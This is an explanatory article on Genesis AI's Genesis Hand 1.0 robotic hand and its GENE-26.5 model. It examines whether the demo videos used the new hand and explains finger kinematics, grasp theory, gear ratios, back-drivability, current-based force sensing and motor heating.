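# Genesis Hand 1.0: the 20-degree-of-freedom robotic hand Genesis AI unveiled with GENE-26.5

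## What Genesis AI unveiled, and which hand performed the tasks

Genesis Hand 1.0 is a five-fingered robotic hand, the size of a human hand, that the robotics company Genesis AI unveiled in May 2026. It has 20 joints with their own motors and a soft covering on the palm and fingers. Genesis showed it together with GENE-26.5, an AI model that turns camera images, touch signals and language instructions into motion commands for a robot. The launch also included a sensor glove that people wear while they work, and the model learns from the recordings of their hands.

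Genesis AI works from Paris and San Carlos, California. Its co-founders include Zhou Xian, the chief executive, and Théophile Gervet, the president and a former researcher at the French AI company Mistral, according to The Rundown Robotics. The company came out of stealth on 1 July 2025 with $105 million in seed funding. The venture firms Eclipse and Khosla Ventures co-led the round, and the other backers included former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, according to Genesis AI (2025). The company was then promising a general robotics platform and a foundation model for robots, a large model that can learn many tasks. It unveiled the hand and the glove ten months later.

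The announcement of 6 May 2026 included a press release, a longer technical post and a video of robot hands at work. In the video, the hands cook a meal in about 20 steps, make a smoothie, pipette liquid in a laboratory, bundle and tape cables, solve a Rubik's Cube, pick up four objects at once with a single hand, and play the piano. According to Genesis, the new hand did not perform these tasks, though viewers might assume it did.

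### Joints, motors and the embodiment gap

A degree of freedom is one independent way a mechanism can move. A door has one, because it only swings on its hinge. The knuckle at the base of a human index finger has two, because it bends toward the palm and moves from side to side. The two joints further along the finger add one each. In a robotic hand, a degree of freedom usually means one joint turning about one axis.

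A robotic hand can have more joints than the robot can control independently. An active degree of freedom has its own motor. Other joints follow a neighbour through a linkage or cable, or give way against a spring. Engineers call a hand with fewer motors than joints underactuated. Such a hand is lighter and cheaper, and a finger whose joints curl together will wrap around a bottle without complex control. But the controller cannot bend the last joint of that finger while holding the middle one still, which fine work sometimes requires.

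Advertised degree-of-freedom totals can include passive joints as well as active ones. 周 and 陈 (2026), in *一只土生土长的杭州灵巧手，如何一亮相就吸引全球目光？*, describe Flex 2, a hand from a young Hangzhou company, as having 23 degrees of freedom, 19 active and 4 passive. Genesis's figure of 20 includes only active ones, so Genesis Hand 1.0 has one more driven joint than Flex 2 despite its lower advertised total.

Genesis wants all these joints because of what roboticists call the embodiment gap, which the company's press release, Genesis AI's *GENE 26.5* (2026), defines as the difference between the human form and the robotic form. If a glove records the angle of every joint in a person's finger, a robot can copy those angles and still miss the point the person touched. When the robot's finger is 10 cm long and the person's is 8 cm, in the same proportions, the robot's outstretched fingertip lands 2 cm too far.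 Bending the finger reduces the error but doesn't eliminate it. A robot that lacks one of the joints can't copy that joint's angle at all.

The usual remedy is retargeting, in which software searches for the robot joint angles that best reproduce what the human hand was doing, such as bringing the thumb and a fingertip together. If the two hands differ much, the match is only approximate. Genesis AI noted in its technical post *GENE-26.5* (2026) that a few millimetres can decide whether a manipulation succeeds, and argued for making the hardware closer to a human hand so that the software has less to correct. By this argument, a robot hand with the size and joints of a human one could reproduce recorded human motions with little adjustment.

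### The specification and its gaps

Nearly everything that Genesis published about the hand at launch fits into one paragraph of the technical post.

| Property | Published at launch |
|---|---|
| Driven joints | 20 active degrees of freedom |
| Response to outside force | Back-drivable |
| Drive | Direct drive, without a definition |
| Size | 1:1 with the human hand, without dimensions |
| Surface | Soft material across the palm and fingers |
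| Weight | Nothing |
| Fingertip force or payload | Nothing |
| Joint speed | Nothing |
| Repeatability | Nothing |
| Service life | Nothing |
| Price | Nothing |

A person can move a back-drivable joint by pushing on the finger. The push travels back through the mechanism to the motor, which lets the hand yield when it bumps into something. A stiffer transmission would block the push. Joints can be more or less back-drivable, and Genesis gave no figure for how hard one has to push.

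"Direct drive" is more ambiguous. Strictly, it means that a motor turns the joint with no gears in between. Hand makers also use it for motors that sit at the joints, as opposed to motors in the forearm that pull on cables. The maker's announcement of a competing hand, *New 5-finger, 20 DOF HX5-D20 hand with ROS 2*, uses it in this looser sense, as the alternative to tendons and linkages. Genesis did not say which sense it meant. Notebookcheck's *Amazing fine motor control*, which draws partly on what the company told Business Insider, reports that the hand has 20 directly integrated motors. That supports the looser sense but does not show whether there are gears.

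The claim of a 1:1 size match is similarly incomplete. Human hands vary a good deal, so the match has to be with a particular hand. Genesis published a clip of its hand next to a human one, and the two may well be very close, but a clip can't replace measurements of finger lengths and joint positions.

In the lower half of the table, weight matters because every gram of the hand reduces what the arm can lift. Fingertip force determines whether a hand can press a stiff button or open a jar. Repeatability is how closely a finger returns to the same position when given the same command, and is the closest thing to a standard measure of precision. A factory would first ask about service life, usually given as a number of open-and-close cycles.

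Other makers publish such numbers. For Flex 2, 周 and 陈 report a palm of about 400 grams, repeatability within 0.2 mm and a life of up to a million cycles. For the same company's Prima 1, a hand with 22 degrees of freedom and no tendons, they report a total weight of 850 grams, a force of at least 15 newtons at a single fingertip (enough to hold up about 1.5 kg) and a stable grip on 20 kg. In September 2026, the Chinese robot maker Unitree priced its Dex5-S, a human-sized hand with 22 active joints, from 39,900 yuan, according to 钛媒体's *灵巧手不是等AGI才用* (2026). These figures come from the manufacturers and call for some caution, but customers can at least hold the manufacturers to them. Vivian Sun, Genesis's vice president of commercial and strategy, could not quote a price for the hands when interviewed for TechRadar's *A robot hand wiping some egg off its fingers with a towel*.

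Genesis published no force, speed or accuracy figures for the hand, so nobody outside the company can check Zhou's claim in the press release that Genesis was presenting the industry's most advanced hand. The missing figures are not evidence that the hand is bad. Genesis presented it as part of its own robots, and a company has less reason to publish a data sheet for a component it is not selling.

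### Which hand was in the videos

Genesis AI's technical post indicates that Genesis Hand 1.0 did not perform the tasks in the videos. The company wrote that all the tasks, including piano playing, used the same hardware platform. In its description of the new hand, it wrote that GENE-26.5 "currently runs on a hardware platform that is already highly dexterous", though there is room to reduce the platform's embodiment gap to the human hand further. It described Genesis Hand 1.0 as the next step in its hardware roadmap and a platform for later work on the model.

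"Hardware platform" cannot mean only the arms and the frame, with the new hand already attached, because the rest of the sentence describes the platform's shortcoming as its remaining distance from the human hand. Genesis uses the future tense to describe how the new hand is supposed to reduce that distance. The clips also fit this account. Genesis Hand 1.0 has its own video, where it appears next to a human hand and then moves its fingers, and none of the captions on the task videos mentions it.

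The rest of the launch gives a different impression. In the press release, Genesis AI introduced a proprietary hand, credited the filmed tasks to "Genesis AI's robotic system", and described hardware of its own that "exactly matches the human hand". Readers will conclude that the proprietary hand cracked the egg, though no sentence quite says so. More seriously, the press release presents the embodiment gap as already closed, while the technical post acknowledges that the platform in use had not fully closed it, and both cannot be true of the hardware in the videos.

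The executives went further than the press release. Sun told TechRadar that the hands are proprietary to Genesis and look exactly like a human hand in function, proportions, size and shape. In Fox News' *New AI brain lets robots move like humans*, Gervet said that "our robotic hands" can follow a 20-step process to make a full omelet, and used the Rubik's Cube to explain the tiny grip adjustments the hands can make. He also said that Genesis had solved the data problem by creating a robotic hand that exactly matches a human one. A reader of that interview would likely conclude that the hand Genesis created was the one that made the omelet.

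On a charitable reading, Sun may have been describing Genesis Hand 1.0 while the reporter was thinking of the video. "Our" can also mean "the ones we use". Genesis's technical post refers to "our bimanual robotic arms" in the same sentence that says the company replaced the vendor's controller, so Genesis was already calling bought-in hardware its own. Gervet also told Fox News that the company was showing the model, the hands and the data system separately for now and would later unveil a robot that combines them. That is consistent with the new hand not yet having been used with the new model. Still, people reading a press release don't normally consider what "our" might mean, and Genesis could have prevented the confusion with one line under the video.

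The press understandably concluded that Genesis's own hand performed the tasks. TechRadar said Genesis built and programmed the hands that made the eggs and solved the cube. The Robot Report's *Genesis AI introduces GENE-26.5 model for more dexterous robot manipulation* (2026) listed the tasks alongside the claim about proprietary hardware and mentioned no other platform. The Rundown Robotics wrote that "Genesis' robotic hands" cracked the eggs. Outlook Business' *Can Robots Really Cook & Play Piano Like Humans?* was the most explicit, saying that Genesis demonstrated the abilities "through Genesis Hand 1.0".

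None of this coverage outweighs the technical post, because the reporters worked from the video, the press release and interviews, and show no sign of separate knowledge about the hardware. The post is also credible because Genesis AI was promoting a new hand and had no reason to invent a different platform and credit it with the cooking. From here on, "demonstration platform" means the arms and hands in the task videos, and "Genesis Hand 1.0" means only the new hand.

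### The Wuji identification

Genesis did not name the maker of the hands on the demonstration platform. Roboticists Matt Freed, York Yang and Chris Paxton identified them from the videos as the Wuji Hand, a commercial product from China.

Its maker, Wuji, was founded in 2019 and first raised outside investment in 2023, according to 中金在线's *与明势创投黄明明，聊聊舞肌“死磕”的非共识* (2026), an article centered on one of the company's investors. Between those years, the founder, Pan Yunzhe, developed motors for robots. Wuji then made hands, followed by a data glove that went on sale in January 2026, four months before Genesis showed its own. In Berlin in October 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, showed a humanoid robot fitted with the Wuji Hand 2, which has 20 degrees of freedom.

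The identification of the hands as Wuji's rests on their appearance in the footage, and no confirmation or denial from Genesis or Wuji has come to light. In at least one clip, which shows the hands cooking eggs, latex gloves partly hide them. Counting joints doesn't help either, because a viewer may count 20 on a Wuji hand, the same number Genesis advertises for its own design.

However, so few commercial hands have this many joints that specialists can recognize them by sight. Genesis states that all the tasks used one hardware platform, so a sound identification from any clip showing the hands without gloves also applies to the clips with gloves. The company bought its arms from a supplier, so buying the hands too would have been consistent with its approach. Using another company's hands would not have undermined its claims for the model either. *French startup unveils AI model that lets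 robots cook, play piano* (Mukherjee, 2026), a summary of the Reuters story on the launch, notes that Genesis told reporters GENE-26.5 can also run robots made by other companies.

The three roboticists probably identified the right manufacturer, but that is much less certain than the claim often made alongside it, that the hands were not Genesis Hand 1.0. That claim comes from Genesis itself and would hold even if all three roboticists were wrong. An earlier in-house prototype, for instance, would fit the technical post equally well and Sun's word "proprietary" rather better.

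If the hands were Wuji's, the complaint about Genesis's wording is more serious. In its press release, Genesis presents the hand as half of its advantage, claiming that competitors have to make do with hardware that does not match the human hand. But the most impressive robot footage in the launch would then have come from a hand that any of those competitors could have ordered.

### What carries over to Genesis Hand 1.0

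The videos are still good evidence about GENE-26.5 and how Genesis trains it. They also show that a robotic hand of roughly human form can do these tasks, which was not obvious a few years ago. If the hands were Wuji's and had 20 driven joints in a similar arrangement, then Genesis Hand 1.0 should also have enough joints to crack an egg with one hand.

It could also fail because two hands with the same number of joints can differ in how hard the fingers press, how much play the mechanism has, how quickly the motors heat up and how well the surface grips. Egg cracking depends on nearly all of these. The surface is the clearest example, because latex touched the egg in the cooking video, so the clip doesn't show how the soft covering Genesis developed for its own hand would perform. The precision figures in the technical post, a tracking error of about 2 mm and a delay of a few milliseconds,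 describe the bought-in arms under Genesis's control software, not the fingers.

Genesis has published no figures for the new hand's strength, accuracy or durability, so it could easily perform worse than the old platform even if it is a better copy of the human hand. Genesis would presumably argue that the closer resemblance means the new hand should at least match the old results. That is a reasonable expectation for anything that depends on shape, but it assumes the new hand is at least as strong, accurate and durable as the old one.

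The claim most weakened is that Genesis AI's hand can take over human motions directly, with no complex retargeting and almost no loss of information. The training results published with that claim come from the demonstration platform, where most of the difficult skills took up to an hour of robot data each, on top of all the human recordings. The launch did not test the prediction that the new hand would need less robot data. That could be tested on Eno, the wheeled robot that Genesis unveiled in June 2026. Fast Company Middle East's *The anti-humanoid* describes Eno's hands as proprietary, with 20 active, back-drivable degrees of freedom. This matches the description of Genesis Hand 1.0, though the article does not use that name.

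## What 20 driven joints let the fingers do

Genesis AI plans to copy human motions directly, which depends on its hand having the same joints as a person's. Whether 20 driven joints are enough depends on how many a human hand has, and that count varies with how many small movements one ignores.

### The joints of a human hand

Each finger has the same four degrees of freedom as the index finger, two at the knuckle and one each at the middle and end joints. According to *The Latest Research Progress on Bionic Artificial Hands*, the thumb has two at the base joint near the wrist and two at the knuckle. The hinge behind the thumbnail adds a fifth. The four fingers and thumb therefore have 21 degrees of freedom in total, not counting the wrist.

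That is the usual count, but there are others. Fabisch, Zai El Amri and colleagues (2025), in *Do Robots Really Need Anthropomorphic Hands?*, treat the thumb's knuckle as a plain hinge and count a minimum of 20. They also cite a count of 24 that includes movements within the palm. *Studying kinematic linkage of finger joints* puts the number above 25. The palm movements are small but useful. When the thumb reaches for the little finger, the bones behind the ring and little fingers swing inward toward it.

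A hand with 20 joints must omit at least one of the 21, along with the palm movements. Designers commonly put four joints in each of the five digits, which makes the thumb's knuckle a simple hinge and the palm rigid. *A 21-DOF Humanoid Dexterous Hand with Hybrid SMA-Motor Actuation* (2025) describes 20 as the common simplification of the human hand that ignores subtle motions, such as the slight twisting of each finger about its length.

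Genesis AI has not confirmed that its hand uses this layout. Its technical post lists "kinematic structure", the arrangement of the joints, among the things a robot hand should match, but neither the post nor the company's *Meet Eno* (2026) gives the number of joints per digit. Humanoid Guide's *Genesis AI unveils Eno, a headless humanoid with dexterous hands*, a summary of a Forbes reporter's visit, adds only that the fingers differ in length.

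Four motors per digit is the most likely arrangement, because it adds up to exactly 20 and comes close to human anatomy, but it is a guess. Genesis could have divided the motors unevenly, as the Shadow Dexterous Hand does. That long-established research hand has 24 joints, of which 20 are controllable. Its thumb alone has five independently driven joints, according to *Thumb*, a page of the hand's documentation. That leaves at most 15 for everything else, too few to give each of the four fingers four.

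### What each joint adds

Bending all three joints curls the finger around an object. Fabisch and colleagues note that precise human grips depend more on the knuckle's sideways movement than on bending the joints independently. A finger that can only bend moves in a single plane, so if the tip of the thumb lies outside that plane, the two pads meet off-center or miss each other.

The sideways movement is also easy to lose in a robot. A human knuckle works like a ball joint, but a robot with motors in its fingers needs two motors there, each with its own axis. *Designing and Teaching Dexterous Robot Hands* (Shaw, 2026) describes designs in which the sideways axis is fixed in the palm. When the finger points along that axis, the motor only spins the finger in place. This happens on the Allegro Hand, a popular research hand, when the finger is straight, and on another design that Shaw built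 for comparison when the finger is bent. Shaw's LEAP Hand has the same number of joints as those two, but its sideways axis is mounted on the moving part of the finger and stays at a right angle to the finger in every position.

The thumb contributes mainly through opposition, its ability to swing across the palm and face the other fingers. In *A Kinematic Analysis of Palm Degrees of Freedom for Enhancing Thumb Opposability*, Kang, Park and colleagues (2026) calculated how much a rigid palm limits this ability. They modeled a 21-joint hand and divided the space around it into cubes about a centimeter wide at adult scale. They counted 155 cubes that both the thumb and the middle finger could reach, 125 for the thumb and index finger, 103 for the thumb and ring finger, and only 13 for the thumb and little finger.

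Adding a joint that folds the palm between the ring and little fingers raised the thumb's shared space with the little finger from 13 cubes to 86, and a second palm joint raised it to 152. With a fixed number of motors, though, adding palm joints means removing joints elsewhere. When Kang and colleagues took one bending joint each from the ring and little fingers to make room for two palm joints, the thumb's shared space with the little finger still rose, to 68 cubes, but its shared space with the ring finger fell from 103 to 72.

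The model leaves out objects and forces, and its results depend on the chosen finger lengths, so its numbers don't apply to Genesis Hand 1.0. But if Genesis put all 20 joints in the digits, a pinch between the thumb and little finger will probably be one of the hand's weaker grips, unless the thumb's placement makes up for the rigid palm.

People can barely move the end joint of a finger on its own. *Biomimetic Tendon-Based Mechanism for Finger Flexion and Extension* describes part of the reason. The tendon that straightens the finger splits into three strips. The central one attaches to the middle bone, and the other two run past the middle joint to the last bone. Straightening the middle joint tightens these side strips, which pull the last bone straight too. When the index finger bends, its end joint turns through roughly 65 to 75 percent of the middle joint's angle, according to *A Novel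 Clinical-Driven Design for Robotic Hand Rehabilitation*.

Whole fingers are linked too. *Evolution, biomechanics, and neurobiology converge to explain selective finger motor control* describes an experiment in which a device turned one finger at the knuckle while the person did nothing. The other fingers moved almost as much as when the person made the same movement deliberately.

A hand with 20 motors can therefore move its joints more independently than the hand it copies. A cheap linkage could replace four of those motors by turning each end joint by two-thirds of the middle joint's angle. But that ratio mostly comes from people opening and closing an empty fist, as *Studying kinematic linkage of finger joints* points out, and contact can change it. A person's own muscles can bend the end joint backward by only about 5 degrees, while outside force can push it to about 30, according to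 Fabisch and colleagues. A fingertip that flattens against the back of a knife uses this extra range. A fixed-ratio linkage can't reproduce that posture, but a separately driven end joint can if it bends back far enough.

### From joint angles to fingertip position

Seen from the side, a finger is a chain of three rigid segments with lengths L1, L2 and L3. Let θ1, θ2 and θ3 be the angles at the knuckle, middle joint and end joint, with zero meaning straight. The position of the fingertip relative to the knuckle is then:

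x = L1 cos θ1 + L2 cos(θ1 + θ2) + L3 cos(θ1 + θ2 + θ3)

y = L1 sin θ1 + L2 sin(θ1 + θ2) + L3 sin(θ1 + θ2 + θ3)

The last segment points in the direction φ = θ1 + θ2 + θ3. Engineers call this calculation forward kinematics.

The three joints control the fingertip's position (x, y) and its angle φ. If a linkage ties the end joint to the middle one, only two controls remain, and the controller can't independently set the angle at which the finger reaches a given point. The extra motor makes this possible, so the controller can set whether the pad or the very tip of the finger touches the object.

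Speeds follow from the same equations. If the joints turn at ω1, ω2 and ω3, in radians per second, the fingertip moves at:

vx = −y ω1 − (y − y1) ω2 − (y − y2) ω3

vy = x ω1 + (x − x1) ω2 + (x − x2) ω3

Here (x1, y1) is the position of the middle joint and (x2, y2) that of the end joint. The factors in front of the joint speeds form a matrix called the Jacobian, which changes as the finger moves. Geometrically, each joint moves the fingertip at a right angle to the line between them, and the farther away the joint is, the faster the tip moves.

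Small errors work the same way. In a straight finger with segments of 45, 25 and 20 mm, the tip is 90 mm from the knuckle, so an error of 1 degree (0.01745 radians) at the knuckle moves the tip by 90 × 0.01745, or about 1.6 mm. The same error moves the tip by 0.8 mm at the middle joint, which is 45 mm from the tip, and by 0.35 mm at the end joint, which is 20 mm from it. If all three joints are off by 1 degree in the same direction, the tip is off by 2.7 mm. Curling the finger reduces the effect of an error at the knuckle. With the middle joint bent by 90 degrees and the end joint by 60, the tip is about 45 mm from the knuckle, and a 1-degree error at the knuckle moves it by about 0.8 mm.

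These lengths are illustrative, not Genesis's own. Genesis says the lab pipetting task it filmed on the demonstration platform requires precision of about a millimeter, so at these lengths an uncorrected one-degree error at one knuckle could spoil it. Cameras and touch can correct some of the error during the task.

A straight finger also cannot move its tip outward, because all three joints move the tip in the same direction, sideways to the finger. Such a posture is called a singularity. Salisbury and Craig point out in *Articulated Hands*, their 1982 paper on the three-fingered Stanford-JPL hand, that a finger that cannot move in some direction cannot exert a controlled force in that direction either. They used the Jacobian to find where errors in joint torque are magnified least at the fingertip, and positioned the three fingers so that these regions met on the surface of a one-inch ball.

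### Why turning an object takes so many joints

In-hand manipulation means using the fingers to move an object while the same hand holds it, as when a person turns a pen around to write. A rigid object can move in six ways, by shifting along three axes and rotating around them. To control all six, the fingertips have to move together without losing their grip.

Salisbury and Craig worked out how many joints this takes. They assumed that friction stops a fingertip from sliding but lets the object pivot around the contact point about all three axes. (A soft fingertip also resists twisting.) Their formula, a version of Grübler's rule for linked mechanisms, adds up the free motions of all joints and contacts and subtracts six for every closed loop.

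Three fingers with three joints each have nine joint motions, and their three contacts add nine more. The fingers and the object form two closed loops, which remove twelve, so the sum is 9 + 9 − 12 = 6 and the object can move in all six ways. With the joints locked, the sum is 9 − 12 = −3, so the grasp has three more constraints than it needs to hold the object still. These correspond to three internal forces, one for each pair of fingertips squeezing the object between them. Nine motors can control the six motions and the three squeezing forces, which are needed because friction only holds while the fingertips press hard enough.

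Salisbury and Craig examined 600 simplified designs and found that 39 allowed full control. They rejected the 33 that relied on frictionless contacts, which cannot twist a ball or a cylinder about its own axis. Of the remaining six, they preferred the one with three fingers that touch the object with their tips, because it was the only design in which the extra joints made the grip more secure.

Other hands fall short of nine controls by different amounts:

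| Fingers holding the object | Joints | Motors | Compared with the nine controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-finger gripper with one motor | 2 | 1 | 8 short |
| Three underactuated fingers, one motor each | 9 | 3 | 6 short |
| Three fingers with three driven joints each | 9 | 9 | Enough |
| Three digits with four driven joints each | 12 | 12 | 3 to spare |

The gripper's only motor sets the squeezing force, so the arm has to turn the object. The underactuated hand has as many joints as the Stanford-JPL hand, but springs and the object's shape determine most of the joints' movement, which makes precise rotation difficult.

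If Genesis Hand 1.0 has four joints per digit, it falls in the last row, with the other two digits free to help or to hold something else. Genesis filmed the demonstration platform gripping four objects at once with one hand, which would probably be hard without spare joints. The full count applies only to fingertip grasps. When a hand wraps around the handle of a frying pan, its joints make the grip firmer but can no longer move the pan in all six ways.

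The theory does not require 20 motors either. A finger whose end joint follows its middle joint still has three independent controls, two at the knuckle and one for the coupled pair, so three such fingers also reach nine. Fabisch and colleagues cite hands with three or four fingers and only four motors that can move an object in all six ways, and a two-finger gripper with a single motor that can move an object in three ways by pushing it against its surroundings. Controlling all six motions at once, without letting go of the object or pushing it against a surface, takes nine controls. Hands with four motors cannot control six motions independently at once, so they presumably have to combine movements in sequence, which may be adequate for turning a part around before inserting it.

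### Why the joint count is a poor measure of dexterity

The number of joints doesn't show how far each one turns or how well the thumb is placed. Shaw compared LEAP Hand with the Allegro Hand, which has the same number of joints, by estimating the volume in which the thumb and index finger can touch: about 1,126 cubic centimeters for LEAP Hand and 409 for Allegro. LEAP Hand also rotated a cube in its grasp much faster, but Shaw reports that it has stronger motors too, so the difference in speed can't be attributed to geometry alone.

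Speed and force vary just as widely. Honda's *Multi-Fingered Hand* presents a hand with 16 driven joints that threads a needle, tightens a small screw and cuts with scissors. Honda gives a joint speed of 180 degrees per second, which would move the tip of a straight 90 mm finger at about 28 cm per second. It also gives a fingertip force of 50 newtons, which would take 4.5 newton-meters of torque at the knuckle if applied at right angles to the same finger. A hand with 20 weak or slow joints could easily be worse at using tools than Honda's hand with 16.

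Still, more joints do seem to help a hand perform more kinds of manipulation. Fabisch and colleagues reviewed 125 papers and recorded which kinds each hand had performed. Hands with more degrees of freedom had shown a wider range of skills, with a correlation of 0.50 across 93 hands. They found no significant correlation between degrees of freedom and the number of ways a hand could move an object within its grasp, and concluded that in-hand manipulation does not benefit from a human-like design.

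That conclusion seems too strong. The main comparison covered only 31 hands and gave a correlation of 0.36, with a confidence interval from −0.04 to 0.67, so the data are compatible with no effect or a large one. In most of the studies, the hands also moved the object in only one to three ways, so the results can't show how the more complex hands would have handled all six.

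## Motors inside the fingers: force, compliance and heat

Neither Genesis AI's launch posts nor Notebookcheck's report gives a gear ratio for Genesis Hand 1.0, but some arithmetic about small motors narrows down what "direct drive" can mean here.

### Two meanings of direct drive

Strict direct drive leaves out the gears because their friction and backlash (play between the teeth) distort the forces that travel from the fingertip back to the motor, according to *Ultra-Low-Impedance Robotic Gripper for High-Bandwidth and Transparent Physical Interaction* (2026). The paper's own three-fingered gripper still has differential gears, which combine the output of several motors.

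Hand makers mostly use the term "direct drive" more loosely. *MIDAS Hand* (Zhu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes its own research hand as "directly-driven", although the motors are servomotors with built-in gears and turn the joints through rigid rods. The paper applies the same label to LEAP Hand, the Allegro Hand, the Wuji Hand and the commercial Sharpa Wave, and contrasts them all with tendon-driven hands. The term is also popular in marketing. Gasgoo's *Inspire Robots Debuts 22-DOF Fully Direct-Drive Dexterous Hand at IROS 2026* (2026), for example, reports on a new hand described that way.

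Between strict direct drive and ordinary gearing lies quasi-direct drive, which pairs a strong motor with a low gear ratio.

### Why a finger motor needs gears

A gear ratio of N means that the motor turns N times for each turn of the joint. Ignoring losses, the gears multiply torque and divide speed:

joint torque = N × motor torque

joint speed = motor speed / N

If the straight 90 mm finger from the earlier example presses with 10 newtons, roughly the weight of a 1 kg bag of flour, the knuckle has to supply a torque of 10 × 0.09 = 0.9 newton-meters (N m).

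*Motor Unit*, a page of the Shadow Dexterous Hand's documentation, lists a 3-watt motor for the finger joints. Shadow mounts these motors in the forearm, and a motor that has to fit inside a finger is unlikely to be much more powerful. If a motor delivers 3 watts at 10,000 revolutions per minute (1,047 radians per second), a plausible speed for one this small, its torque is 3 / 1,047, or about 0.00287 N m. Reaching 0.9 N m then takes a gear ratio of about 314 to 1, or about 450 to 1 if the gears lose 30 percent of the torque.

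Without gears, the same motor would press with 0.03 newtons at the fingertip, the weight of a 3-gram coin. A motor ten times as strong would press with 0.3 newtons, about half the weight of an egg. So Genesis Hand 1.0 almost certainly has gears or some other reduction between its motors and joints, and Genesis uses "direct drive" in the looser sense.

Shadow's figures suggest the estimate is about right. Its small motors have 131:1 gearboxes, and each pulls on a tendon with up to 65 newtons continuously or 110 newtons at full power. If we assume the tendon acts 10 mm from the joint's axis, those forces produce torques of 0.65 and 1.1 N m. A 90 mm finger could then press with about 7 newtons continuously and 12 newtons at full power.

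### What happens when something pushes back

Gears also magnify the motor's resistance to being moved. When an outside push accelerates the joint, the rotor (the spinning part of the motor) has to accelerate N times as fast. That takes N times the torque at the motor, and the gears multiply this torque by N again on its way to the joint:

reflected inertia = N² × rotor inertia

Dividing this by the square of the finger's length gives the extra mass that someone pushing on the fingertip would have to move. The table assumes the 3-watt motor above, a rotor inertia of 0.5 gram-square centimeters and no losses.

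| Gear ratio | Force at the tip of a 90 mm finger | Extra mass at the fingertip |
|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 0.03 N | 0.006 g |
| 10:1 | 0.3 N | 0.6 g |
| 100:1 | 3.2 N | 62 g |
| 314:1 | 10 N | 610 g |

At the ratio that provides 10 newtons, one fingertip is as hard to accelerate as an object heavier than a complete Wuji Hand, which Zhu and colleagues list at under 600 grams. If the finger hits a glass, the glass takes the impact of that apparent mass.

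*AthenaZero* (2026), which describes a robot with low-inertia arms, notes that in theory a wider motor doesn't reduce reflected inertia if the motor's mass and the required joint torque stay the same. Doubling the diameter doubles the torque, which halves the gear ratio needed, but it also quadruples the rotor's inertia, and the two effects cancel. In practice, a wider motor still helps because it needs fewer gears, which add their own friction and inertia. Making the motor twice as long, and so twice as heavy, does halve the reflected inertia, because the torque and rotor inertia both double and the gear ratio halves. But a finger has little room for a wider or longer motor.

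Friction also makes the joint harder to push, even slowly, when inertia barely matters. Gears multiply the motor's own friction by N, and with enough friction the joint won't move at all.

Zhu and colleagues measured this on three hands. They switched off the motors, locked every joint except one, and pushed with a force gauge until that joint began to turn. Their own hand needed about 0.02 N m at every driven joint. The Sharpa Wave needed between 0.03 and 0.62 N m, with 0.35 N m at the knuckle. They could not turn the Wuji Hand's joints at all. On a 90 mm finger, 0.02 N m takes a push of 0.2 newtons at the tip, and 0.35 N m takes almost 4 newtons.

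The team was comparing its own design with commercial products, but it used the same procedure on all three hands, and the differences are too large to come from small errors in the method. The team describes all three as directly driven, so a hand with that label evidently isn't always back-drivable. Zhu and colleagues also conclude that their joints yield to sudden loads, but this is less certain, because a slow push doesn't show how much inertia a sudden one would meet.

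If the roboticists correctly identified the demonstration platform's hands as Wuji's, and Genesis hadn't modified them, the Wuji result implies that the hands in the launch videos cooked and pipetted without back-drivable fingers. The videos would then provide no evidence about how Genesis Hand 1.0 yields to a push. They would also show that a robot can do these tasks without back-drivable fingers, perhaps because some of the give came from the platform's arms. Genesis ran the arms under impedance control, in which software makes a joint behave like a spring.

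Software can do the same for fingers. A common controller sets the joint torque by the rule

τ = Kp (q_ref − q) − Kd q̇

Here q is the joint's angle, q_ref the target angle and q̇ the joint's speed, while Kp acts as the stiffness of a spring and Kd as damping. If the target lies slightly inside an object, the finger presses with a force proportional to the remaining gap. With Kp at 5 N m per radian and a gap of 0.1 radians (about 6 degrees), the torque is 0.5 N m, which gives 5.6 newtons at the tip of the 90 mm finger. A low Kp makes the finger gentle, but friction and reflected inertia remain, and the software can compensate for them only if it detects the contact and reacts in time.

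### Estimating contact force from motor current

A motor's torque is nearly proportional to the current through it, so a hand can estimate how hard it is pressing without any sensor in the fingertip. For a straight finger that is holding still,

F = (N × k × I − friction torque) / L

where I is the current, k the motor's torque per ampere, and L the finger's length. In other postures, the Jacobian relates joint torques to fingertip force. *AthenaZero* recommends this method for arms with low gear ratios, because it removes the need for strain-gauge torque sensors, whose readings drift with heat and impacts.

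Friction makes it hard to estimate fingertip force from motor current. When a finger is still, friction can either help the motor hold the grip or oppose it, and the current is the same in both cases. If the current corresponds to 0.9 N m at the knuckle, the true fingertip force lies between 9.8 and 10.2 newtons with 0.02 N m of friction, but between 6.1 and 13.9 newtons with 0.35 N m. The real uncertainty is probably larger, since Zhu and colleagues measured friction in unloaded joints and gear friction usually grows with load.

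The method can still work on ordinary hands. *Current as Touch* (Ma, Yao and colleagues, 2026) compared motor current and joint position with force sensor readings on two hands, Unitree's Dex3 and LEAP Hand. A simple statistical model predicted the contact force with a typical error equivalent to 10 grams on Dex3 and 18 grams on LEAP Hand. Such a model can account for friction that behaves the same way each time, but it would have more trouble with friction that changes as the gears warm up or wear.

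Ma and colleagues trained a model to choose the target angle in the spring rule above from current and joint angles, rather than from the force estimate. They tested it by having people control the hand remotely to stack foam cups. When novices' hand motions went straight to the robot, it deformed 43 percent of the cups. With a version of the model that didn't use current, the robot deformed 15 percent but failed to grasp in 77 percent of attempts. With current included, it deformed none and failed to grasp in 7 percent. Position alone evidently wasn't enough for the model to choose a grip that was both gentle and firm.

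The evidence is less encouraging for larger forces. *GIFT* (2026), a study that transfers grip forces from a sensor glove to a robot hand without touch sensors, reports that its current-based force readings are approximate in absolute terms and saturate near 5 newtons, half the force in the worked example. Genesis hasn't said whether its hand estimates force from current, but a low back-drive torque would make such estimates more useful.

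### Holding a grip without overheating

A finger that squeezes a bottle without moving does no mechanical work, because work is force times distance. The motor still needs current to maintain its torque, and all the electrical power becomes heat:

heat = I² × R, with I = motor torque / k

R is the resistance of the windings. Squeezing twice as hard takes twice the current and produces four times the heat. Halving the gear ratio has the same effect, because the motor must supply twice the torque for the same grip. A low ratio makes a finger easy to push back, but it also makes the finger heat up more for the same grip.

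Friction badly degrades force sensing, but it helps the hand hold a grip. In a knuckle with 0.35 N m of friction, the motor could in principle reduce its torque from 0.9 to 0.55 N m without losing its grip, which would cut the heat by more than 60 percent. A joint that can't be pushed back at all can hold an object with the motor off, while a freely back-drivable hand has to draw current for as long as it holds on.

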